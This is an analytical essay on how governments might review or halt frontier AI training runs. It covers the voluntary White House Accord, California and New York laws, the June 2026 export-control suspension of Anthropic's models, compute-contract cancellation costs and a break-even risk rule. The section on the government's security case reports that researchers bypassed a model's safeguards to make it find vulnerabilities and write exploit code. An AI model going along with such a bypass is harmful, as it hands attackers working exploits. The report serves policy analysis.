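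A later document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does cover training. Six companies signed it on 29 September, agreeing to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons during both training and deployment, and to submit to outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord is one page long and voluntary, and the president described it as "self-policing". On 3 December the signatories agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and that by 31 January 2027 each would aim to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor with access during pretraining could be valuable, but the Accord gives the government no power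 to act on what the auditor finds.

### State laws, and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about a third of the example cluster's daily cost. The law applies to a developer once training begins, but state officials cannot order the developer to stop.

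New York's RAISE Act is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

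China requires approval at a late stage. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The filing requirement does not cover research or training without a public service.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could remove a model from the market within hours. Ten days earlier, it had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems.

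At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The Commerce Department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

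Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It described this as withdrawing a commercial product that had reached hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available, which limited the disruption, but companies that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it without warning.

Access came back in stages:

| Date (2026) | Event |
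|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use, 19 days after the shutdown |

In between, Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to help with testing, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government research. In the letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited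 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved users at any time.

The order came too late to save any of the money spent on training. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and had to do the work on the classifier, and its customers were disrupted. Officials could have required the same safeguards in a review before release, without cutting anybody off. They had an opportunity to do so, because Anthropic gave the government and outside testers access to the model in the weeks before launch, but no rule required officials to raise any objection by a set date.

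### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

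Mayer Brown's lawyers consider the use of both powers novel. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, but this letter covered the model itself. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority. The licence requirement also covered Canadians, which is odd because the rule it was based on concerns specific countries' intelligence services.

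Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. An 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) raised questions about the same legal theory and its implications for other AI developers. Anthropic chose to negotiate. The controls were lifted after 18 days, so the courts have had little opportunity to rule on whether the department acted within its authority, and the next developer to receive such a directive will face the same uncertainty.

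Unlike the other American measures, this power might also apply to training. The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. Mayer Brown warns that a licence requirement, read broadly, could cover foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems inside a company. If the department sent the example developer such a letter on 1 June 2028, halfway through pretraining, the developer would have to take its foreign staff off the run or stop it. American staff could lawfully continue. For a company that depends on foreign researchers, this might amount to a halt, at a point when the company could still avoid spending $110 million. Nobody has yet used the power this way.

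### The government's security case

Officials were worried about hacking. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

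Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that account, a temporary block makes sense because defenders could use the time to fix flaws before attackers found them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon.

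Anthropic disputed the evidence. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. These are Anthropic's own tests of one technique, and they don't rule out a more harmful one. The company expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

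Even so, the government has offered little public justification. When asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have classified evidence that explains the difference, but they have not said publicly why the models were too dangerous on 12 June and safe enough on 30 June.

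### Objections to unpublished criteria

Few of the critics think governments should have no such power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a process set by statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that a president can now decide in secret which models are released and who gets them first, and could use that power to favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested.

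OpenAI's experience supports the phrase "de facto licensing". On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable order, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of the open launch it had planned. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but a competitor had just lost its newest products in an evening. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the Fable letter, as they normally would a licence application, and said they didn't need to.

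The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the framework are large, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

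Governments have good reason to keep hacking tests secret, because attackers would learn from a published test what to look for and developers would learn what to train for. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this and proposes an approach that export control has used for decades, in which governments published the thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needed a licence, but kept their assessment methods classified. For AI models, De Mooy wants public categories of dangerous ability, a time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model by default, written reasons for any restriction, and an appeal to another authority.

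De Mooy also argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run completes, whether the government will review the model. The example developer would need to know earlier, because it commits $600 million on 2 March 2027 and can allow for the risk of a blocked release only if it knows by then what would cause one.

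## Computing contracts and the cost of cancelling

The example developer's $600 million contract, with a fixed price for six fixed months, is simpler than most contracts AI companies sign. A company's cancellation liability is what it must pay for ending a contract or for using less than it agreed to buy. Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public account of these liabilities, because the company had to tell investors which payments it could not avoid.

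### Four kinds of contract

Under a minimum-spend cloud agreement, the customer promises to buy a set amount of computing over several years. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Mint describes a "true-up" provision, under which Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a similar term for Google. Anthropic raised the Google minimum in its November filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the combined Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimums at $276.2 billion.

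The developer pays for any shortfall, but halting a run need not cause one. If the run would have used $540 million of Amazon's computing, that is half a percent of the ten-year minimum, and Anthropic could buy that much later, but only if Amazon measures spending over the whole term. Yearly minimums would leave less room to catch up, though the public accounts of the deal don't mention any.

An equipment lease gives the customer particular machines for a fixed period. Anthropic has five-year leases, arranged with the chip designer Broadcom, on Google's AI chips (called TPUs), at a total rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. If the chips sit idle for a month, Anthropic can't put that month's rent toward later use. Missing a payment would be worse. According to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, some defaults could make much of the lease debt due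 at once and limit Anthropic's use of a $42 billion Broadcom loan facility meant to help pay the rent.

When a customer can cancel computing capacity on notice, the supplier bears most of the risk. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, described such a deal in its prospectus. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total about $45 billion, but at any time SpaceX could count on only the payments for the notice period, about $3.75 billion.

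The two companies have since enlarged the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that the 90-day exit becomes available after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, Anthropic would pay roughly $9.3 billion in fees during the notice period if it left, and could keep using the chips until the period ended. The supplier can also leave on 90 days' notice. Pretraining takes four months in the example, so a supplier that gave notice on the first day could take the cluster back before the run finished.

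A reservation secures capacity that the supplier hasn't delivered yet and may not have built. Nscale, a data center company, bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Anthropic also has a $41.3 billion deal with another supplier, Lambda, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time. These terms protect Anthropic if a supplier is late, but they don't appear to let it refuse the machines if it cancels the training run it wanted them for.

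| Contract type | Anthropic's largest examples | Ways out for Anthropic | Who bears the loss if a run halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spend | Google ($121.3bn), Amazon ($110.0bn), Microsoft ($44.9bn) | A serious breach that the supplier fails to fix; for Microsoft, also undelivered capacity | Anthropic, if its total spending falls short |
| Equipment lease | Broadcom (about $161.2bn) | Default only | Anthropic while it can pay, then guarantors and lenders |
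| Cancellable on notice | SpaceX (up to $120.5bn) | 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Anthropic for 90 days, then SpaceX |
| Reservation | Nscale (up to $44.6bn), Lambda (about $41.3bn) | Mostly late delivery or breach | Anthropic once the capacity arrives |

Halting the same run could therefore cost a developer three months' fees or five years' rent, depending on which chips it had planned to use. A company that expects to decide partway through a run whether to continue has good reason to use cancellable capacity, though the supplier could then cancel first.

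### What the published totals include

Between late September and mid-November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Some of the increase came from new deals, but much of it from differences in what was counted.

| Date (2026) | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518bn | Expected spending with six partners, mostly over seven to ten years |
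| 26 October | $782bn to $807bn | Deals named in the public prospectus, adding Nscale, Lambda, a larger SpaceX deal and reserved TPUs |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated |

The September figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw, and CNA carried the report. Anthropic told investors that about 80 percent of the sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share comes from the deals with Google ($111.1 billion at the time), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and the Broadcom leases ($161.2 billion), which add up to $413.7 billion. Adding xAI at its $84.5 billion maximum and the chipmaker AMD at $20 billion brings the total to $518.2 billion. Anthropic described the total as a minimum, but the total seems to count the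 cancellable xAI deal at its maximum.

Tom's Hardware produced the October range by adding up minimums, maximums and estimates. The same four suppliers accounted for $430.6 billion of it, a little over half. Anthropic's fixed obligations hadn't shrunk, but the total had grown to include more conditional deals, including $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that suppliers are to deliver between 2028 and 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating a similar $807 billion estimate as fixed liabilities. Fortune's total from the prospectus was only $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

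Anthropic's total is larger partly because it runs much further into the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that this November total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount.

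Some contracts are hard to find. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners. The network company Akamai reports a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus doesn't mention Akamai by name.

### What freed capacity is worth

None of these totals is the cost of halting one run. The example developer's owed cost on 1 April 2028 is $540 million, less than 1 percent of the $70.7 billion Anthropic must pay in the year to September 2027. How much of that $540 million a halt would waste depends on the reuse value of the freed chips.

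A large developer has plenty of other work for the chips it has contracted for. Anthropic can use them to serve customers, do safety research or run smaller experiments, as it did while it postponed pretraining, and its software can spread jobs across chips from four makers. It has also been short of capacity. Rijo reports that it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

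In a market like that, reusing the cluster can be worth more than the rent. Suppose the example developer halts before pretraining, with $540 million still owed. If it uses the cluster to replace short-term compute that costs 20 percent more, the freed capacity is worth $648 million. If it can use or resell the capacity at only half price, it loses $270 million. If the chips mostly sit idle and the developer recovers a tenth of the rent, it loses $486 million. The contract is the same in all three cases, so a reviewer estimating the cost of a halt needs an estimate of demand for computing as well as the contract.

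*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of Anthropic's computing costs are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Amodei has said the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

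TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have built their systems around TPUs, according to Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. A developer may also need its supplier's permission to sublet, but the public descriptions of Anthropic's contracts don't cover this.

### If every developer has to stop

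An industry-wide halt would cost much more per run than cancelling a single run, because it would remove many of the other uses for the computing capacity at once. How much more depends on what the halt covers.

About two-thirds of Anthropic's computing budget goes to training, research and internal use. If governments stopped all of that work, customers would have to use about three times as much computing to keep every chip busy. Other developers would also be seeking customers for their idle chips, so prices would probably collapse.

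A ban on only the largest final runs would free far less computing. If final runs take about a tenth of Anthropic's research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, the ban would free around 6 percent of all its computing, which other work might absorb within months. This figure is rough because it combines data from two companies and two different years. The amount freed would also grow over time, because many experiments prepare for a large run and would be much less useful if that run couldn't happen.

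A broad halt would quickly affect cloud companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI account for roughly half of a $2 trillion backlog of orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

### Whether a government order would excuse payment

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control, such as a war or a government order, prevents it from doing what it promised. Such a clause would probably not help a developer much, because the developer has mainly promised to pay, and an order to stop training doesn't prevent it from paying. Amazon's standard public customer agreement lists government orders among the events beyond a party's control, but it still requires customers to pay their bills. Anthropic negotiated its own terms, which may be different.

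If a contract has no suitable clause, American courts can still excuse a party when a government order makes its performance impracticable or destroys the purpose of the deal, but they rarely do. When New York closed shops during the COVID-19 pandemic, its courts mostly still required tenants to pay their rent. A developer ordered to halt a training run would have a weaker case than those tenants, because its cluster could still do other work.

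Leases are usually stricter still. Many equipment leases contain a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the customer to keep paying rent no matter what happens. Lenders like these clauses because the rent repays their loans. Anthropic's Broadcom leases may well have one, but public accounts don't mention one.

A change-of-law clause would be more useful because it lets a party renegotiate or leave if new rules make the deal illegal or much more expensive. Tom's Hardware lists exits from Anthropic's contracts for breach, default, late delivery and notice, but none for government orders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus, but American rules allow companies to black out sensitive terms in them. The public accounts therefore leave it unclear whether Anthropic could leave any of these contracts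 if a government ordered it to stop training.

The example developer could ask for such a clause before signing on 2 March 2027. Its supplier would then carry the risk of a ban, and would probably want a higher price or a larger deposit in return.

Which company bears the cost of an order to stop a training run could depend as much on who receives the order as on the wording. If officials tell the developer not to train, the supplier still offers the machines and the developer still owes the money. If they tell the data center to switch the machines off, the supplier can't provide the computing capacity. Under terms like Nscale's, Anthropic would then owe nothing for the missing capacity, and the supplier and its lenders would take the loss.

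### Whether a state would owe compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a developer might argue that a halt had taken the value of its contracts. The precedents are mostly against this argument. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a low price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court refused the buyer compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract.

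Temporary bans are also hard to challenge. The Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A court would consider how badly the rule hurt the owner, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of government action involved. If the government seized a cluster and used it for its own work, the owner would have a much better claim.

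European governments have sometimes compensated companies for losses caused by a change in policy. Germany extended the permitted life of its nuclear plants in late 2010, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident a few months later. Its Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016, but ruled that the operators deserved compensation for some of their losses, including investments they had made relying on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. Part of that settled a separate claim that Vattenfall, a Swedish company, had brought under an investment treaty.

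The German case suggests that compensation depends heavily on what the state has led companies to expect. A government that approves a run, then withdraws approval after the developer has signed for a cluster, may face a serious claim. If it publishes its rules before the developer signs, it will probably owe little or nothing. A general promise of compensation would let developers sign large contracts early and leave taxpayers to cover the cost of cancelling them.

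### How losses reach lenders and suppliers

Lenders lose nothing while the developer keeps paying, and one halted run is unlikely to stop a large company from paying. UA.News reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines on 30 September 2026, about twice what falls due over the following year. A small company with one cluster and one model could struggle to pay much sooner.

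A broad halt that cut Anthropic's revenue could also make its borrowing more expensive when it most needed the money. Anthropic can sell notes to Broadcom to help pay its rent, at an interest rate of 9 percent that rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, so part of the loss would fall on the other shareholders.

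If Anthropic stopped paying altogether for TPUs it leases, Broadcom and the lenders who financed them could bear the loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such financing, worth $34.5 billion. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Senior lenders provide $30 billion and are repaid first. Junior lenders provide $4.5 billion without a guarantee and receive 8.5 percent interest for the extra risk. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold, and it covers the senior lenders' remaining shortfall up to about $29 billion.

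The table shows who would lose if the company had borrowed the full amount, repaid none of it and recovered nothing from Anthropic itself.

| Machines sell for ($bn) | Broadcom pays ($bn) | Senior lenders lose ($bn) | Junior lenders lose ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 13 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

Anthropic's actual exposure builds up more slowly, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive.

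Broadcom has given a weaker guarantee on a $63 billion financing that banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced in October. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. For every $100 outstanding, a sale at $50 would cost Broadcom $22.50 and the financiers $27.50. Google similarly gives partial protection to lenders who are owed about $15.2 billion on five data centers, in case the company that rents them on Anthropic's behalf stops paying.

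These guarantees would work well if one developer failed in a healthy market, because somebody else would want the chips. In an industry-wide halt, developers might default while the resale price of their chips was collapsing. Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantees while losing orders from Anthropic, which is likely to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has noted that supplier guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

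## How the same run can fail a review before spending and pass it afterwards

A careful reviewer can be right to reject a training run one year and to let it continue the next, without changing their estimate of its dangers. By the second review, the developer has signed contracts like those above, so stopping the run saves much less money than it would have before.

### The rule

Suppose for now that one decision-maker gets all the benefits of a run and bears all its costs, including any harm. The decision then depends on seven quantities, all in money except the probability:

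- *B* is the expected benefit of the finished model, leaving the harm aside.
- *H* is the size of a specified harm, and *p* is the probability that the run causes it.
- *S*, *L* and *A* are the sunk, owed and avoidable costs as they will stand at the later review.
- *R* is the reuse value of the computing capacity that a halt would free.

Estimating *B*, *H* and *p* is difficult, and the next section deals with it. The rule itself needs only subtraction.

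Before the developer commits anything, it can still avoid all three costs. Refusing the run leaves everyone at zero, so the run should go ahead only if it does better than that:

$$B - (S + L + A) - pH > 0$$

At the later review the developer has spent *S* and must pay *L* whatever happens. Finishing the run leaves a total of *B − S − L − A − pH*. Halting it leaves *R − S − L*. Since *S* and *L* are on both sides they cancel, and the run should continue if

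$$B - A - pH > R$$

Solving each condition for *p* gives the break-even probability, at which going ahead and stopping are equally good:

$$p_{\text{before}} = \frac{B - S - L - A}{H} \qquad p_{\text{after}} = \frac{B - A - R}{H}$$

$$p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} = \frac{S + L - R}{H}$$

Committing the money raises the tolerable risk. The increase equals the amount the developer has spent or owes and can't recover by reusing the cluster, divided by the size of the harm.

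### A worked example

A run larger than the $810 million one might have these invented figures, in billions of dollars: *B* = 9, *S* = 3, *L* = 1, *A* = 1 and *H* = 1,000. Before any commitment, the break-even probability is (9 − 5)/1,000, or 0.4 percent. Afterwards, the probability is (9 − 1)/1,000, or 0.8 percent, if the freed capacity is worthless, and 0.72 percent if the developer could reuse that capacity for something worth $0.8 billion.

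Now suppose the reviewer puts the probability of the harm at 0.6 percent, so the expected harm is 6.

| Review | Total if the run goes ahead ($bn) | Total if it doesn't ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any commitment | −2 | 0 | Refuse |
| Afterwards, *R* = 0 | −2 | −4 | Continue |
| Afterwards, *R* = 0.8 | −2 | −3.2 | Continue |

The run is as bad a prospect at the second review as at the first. It passes because halting now means losing 4 and getting nothing, which is 2 worse than finishing. With *R* = 0.8, finishing is still better by 1.2.

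The reasoning is sound in both reviews, though the change of result can look like a mistake. The usual warning about sunk costs is against finishing a bad project just because it has already cost so much. That warning is correct, and the later test respects it by leaving out *S*. But leaving out *S* also makes the rest of the run look cheap, because the reviewer compares the whole benefit of 9 with a remaining bill of 1. A reviewer who put the 4 back into the second test would get −2 again, halt the run, and leave everyone 2 worse off than if it had continued.

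The two reviews have different outcomes only when *p* lies between the two break-even probabilities. At 0.3 percent the run passes both, and at 1 percent it fails both. The gap matters most when new evidence arrives partway through the run. If tests on a checkpoint raise the estimated risk from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, the new estimate would have been high enough to prevent the run from starting, but it would have to pass 0.8 percent to justify stopping.

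The break-even probability rises by the largest factor for runs that only just deserved approval. With *B* = 5.5 and the other figures unchanged, it rises ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.45 percent. A larger harm lowers both probabilities but keeps their ratio the same. At *H* = 10,000, the original probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.08 percent.

### How reuse changes the size of the gap

In the $810 million run, signing for the cluster turns $600 million of avoidable cost into money already spent or owed. If the harm is $1 trillion and there is no gain from reuse, signing raises the break-even probability by 0.06 percentage points. The thirteen months between signing and the start of pretraining raise it by only another 0.005 percentage points.

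Reuse can cancel nearly all of this. By 1 April 2028 the developer has spent or owes $660 million. The three market conditions from the section on contracts give very different results:

| Market for the freed cluster | Reuse value ($m) | Unrecovered commitment ($m) | Rise in break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces dearer short-term compute | 648 | 12 | 0.001 |
| Worth half the rent | 270 | 390 | 0.039 |
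| Worth a tenth of the rent | 54 | 606 | 0.061 |

When compute is scarce, a review in April 2028 should therefore reach almost the same answer as one held before the contract. If prices rose far enough for *R* to exceed *S* + *L*, the later review would be stricter, because the chips would be too valuable to use on a marginal run. An industry-wide halt would move every developer towards the bottom row.

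### What official guidance requires

Governments have applied the same logic to their own projects for decades. Under *The Green Book* (2026), the appraisal manual that UK government departments must follow, analysts must "not include sunk costs in appraisal". They should, however, consider what else they could do with resources the government has already paid for, such as selling them. The value of those alternatives is *R*, so following the guidance means leaving out *S* and counting *R*. Analysts should also calculate "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would stop an option from being value for money. A break-even probability is a switching value for *p*.

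The American equivalent, the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), directs agencies to ignore both sunk costs and "realized benefits", the gains a project has already delivered. Past experience counts only as evidence about future costs and benefits. If the first half of a run cost twice its budget, the overspend is irrelevant as a cost, but it's a good reason to raise the estimate of *A*. The Circular values resources by what they would return in their most productive use elsewhere, so *R* matters here too.

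The 1992 text is the current one. Its replacement, OMB's *Circular No. A-94* (2023), was a little looser about past costs. They should "typically not count", but analysts could sometimes include planning or design costs to show a project's overall net benefits. In April 2025 the office's director, Vought (2025), revoked that edition and reinstated the old one in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates for some uses of the circular in March. The 2023 edition expressly covered decisions to shrink or stop a programme. The reinstated text mentions only decisions to start, renew or expand one, though the same arithmetic works for decisions to shrink or stop.

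Neither manual binds a private developer deciding about its own run. They would matter if a government appraised a rule about training runs or paid for a run itself.

Reporting both tests is probably more useful than choosing one. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers does this for projects under construction. It reports a benefit-cost ratio for the whole project and a second ratio of remaining benefits to remaining costs, and must update both if the prices behind them are more than five fiscal years old. In the worked example, counting the expected harm of 6 as a cost, the whole-project ratio is 9/11, or 0.82, and the remaining ratio is 9/7, or 1.29. A board that saw both ratios would know that it was continuing a run it should not have started, and might take that into account before signing the next contract.

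### Cancellation payments as transfers

This section has so far assumed a single decision-maker, which leaves out a difference between the company and everyone else. Suppose a developer can halt a run and save $1 billion of future computing, but only by paying a $0.5 billion cancellation fee. It pays at least $0.5 billion either way, so half of the $1 billion is an owed cost and only the other half is avoidable. If a rival's release has cut the finished model's value to $0.7 billion, then, ignoring any risk of harm, the company finishes the run because it loses $0.3 billion by finishing and $0.5 billion by halting.

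Finishing the run is the wrong choice for society because it uses $1 billion worth of chip time and electricity to make something worth $0.7 billion. Halting uses up no resources. It moves $0.5 billion from the developer to the supplier and frees the machines for someone else.

Economists call a payment like a cancellation fee a transfer. The UK government manual defines a transfer as money that changes hands without a good or service in return, and gives penalties and fines as examples. Transfers cancel out in the total, but analysts must still show who gains and who loses. OMB likewise excludes transfers from the calculation and asks agencies to discuss their distributional effects separately.

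The two companies may negotiate the better outcome themselves. If the supplier accepted $0.2 billion instead, the developer would prefer to halt, and the supplier would have $0.2 billion and a cluster to rent out again. A reviewer should therefore be wary of assuming that the developer would pay the full fee in the contract.

Signing the contract also affects society differently from the developer. When the example developer signs in March 2027, it owes $540 million, but no chip has yet worked on the run. If the machines already exist and others want them, the contract has used up very little, and society's break-even probability should hardly move. It rises later, as the run consumes chip time that nobody can get back. It rises earlier if the contract leads the supplier to build something that would be worth little to other customers.

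Part of the payment becomes a real cost in two situations. The first is when the money goes abroad. The British manual counts costs and benefits to UK residents, so a fee that a British developer pays to a foreign cloud company is a loss with no matching gain. The American Circular similarly focuses on US citizens and has agencies report effects outside the country separately. A national appraisal can therefore favour finishing a run that a worldwide appraisal would favour halting.

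In the other case, the payment bankrupts the developer. Lawyers and administrators cost money, machines may stand idle while courts decide who controls them, and useful projects may end when the company does. The reviewer should count those losses, but not the fee that caused them. If halting the run in the worked example caused $0.3 billion of such losses, the later break-even probability would rise by another 0.03 percentage points, an increase that would not occur if the company could pay the fee and survive.

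Counting only domestic effects lowers the estimated harm much more than the fee. Suppose that only $200 billion of the $1,000 billion in harm would fall on the country doing the appraisal, along with all the benefits and costs. The break-even probabilities would rise from 0.4 and 0.8 percent to 2 and 4 percent. The 2023 American edition allowed agencies to include effects on foreigners abroad in some circumstances. The reinstated text keeps those effects out of the main calculation and puts them in a separate report, which could matter more than the headline figure for a danger that crosses borders.

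### Where the company and the regulator disagree

A company's calculation differs from society's mostly because of *H*. The company's owners can lose no more than it is worth, so they have little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $1,000 billion. Suppose the developer in the worked example would bear $50 billion of the harm and receive $7 billion of the $9 billion benefit, and customers would receive the rest of the benefit. The developer pays the whole $5 billion cost, and *R* is zero.

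| | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability before commitment | 4% | 0.4% |
| Break-even probability afterwards | 12% | 0.8% |
| Net value at *p* = 0.6%, before ($bn) | +1.7 | −2 |
| Net value at *p* = 0.6%, afterwards ($bn) | +5.7 | +2 |

At 0.6 percent, the regulator disagrees with the company before the money is committed and agrees afterwards, despite having learned nothing new about the model. At 1 percent, they would disagree both times. The company would still want to finish the run, but the regulator would be right to halt it even though $4 billion had already been spent.

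The company is sometimes less eager than society to go ahead. A developer that expected to capture only $4.5 billion of the benefit would turn down this run even if it were perfectly safe, although society would gain $4 billion from it. A developer can also overvalue a run, because part of its expected revenue may be sales it takes from a rival with a similar model, and those sales add little to *B*. OMB warns agencies about the same mistake with subsidies that replace activity that would have happened anyway.

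### Whether the rule rewards whoever spends first

If a regulator ignores sunk costs, a developer whose run would fail the first review can skip it, spend $4 billion and pass the second. This is a serious objection, and economists have long known its general form.

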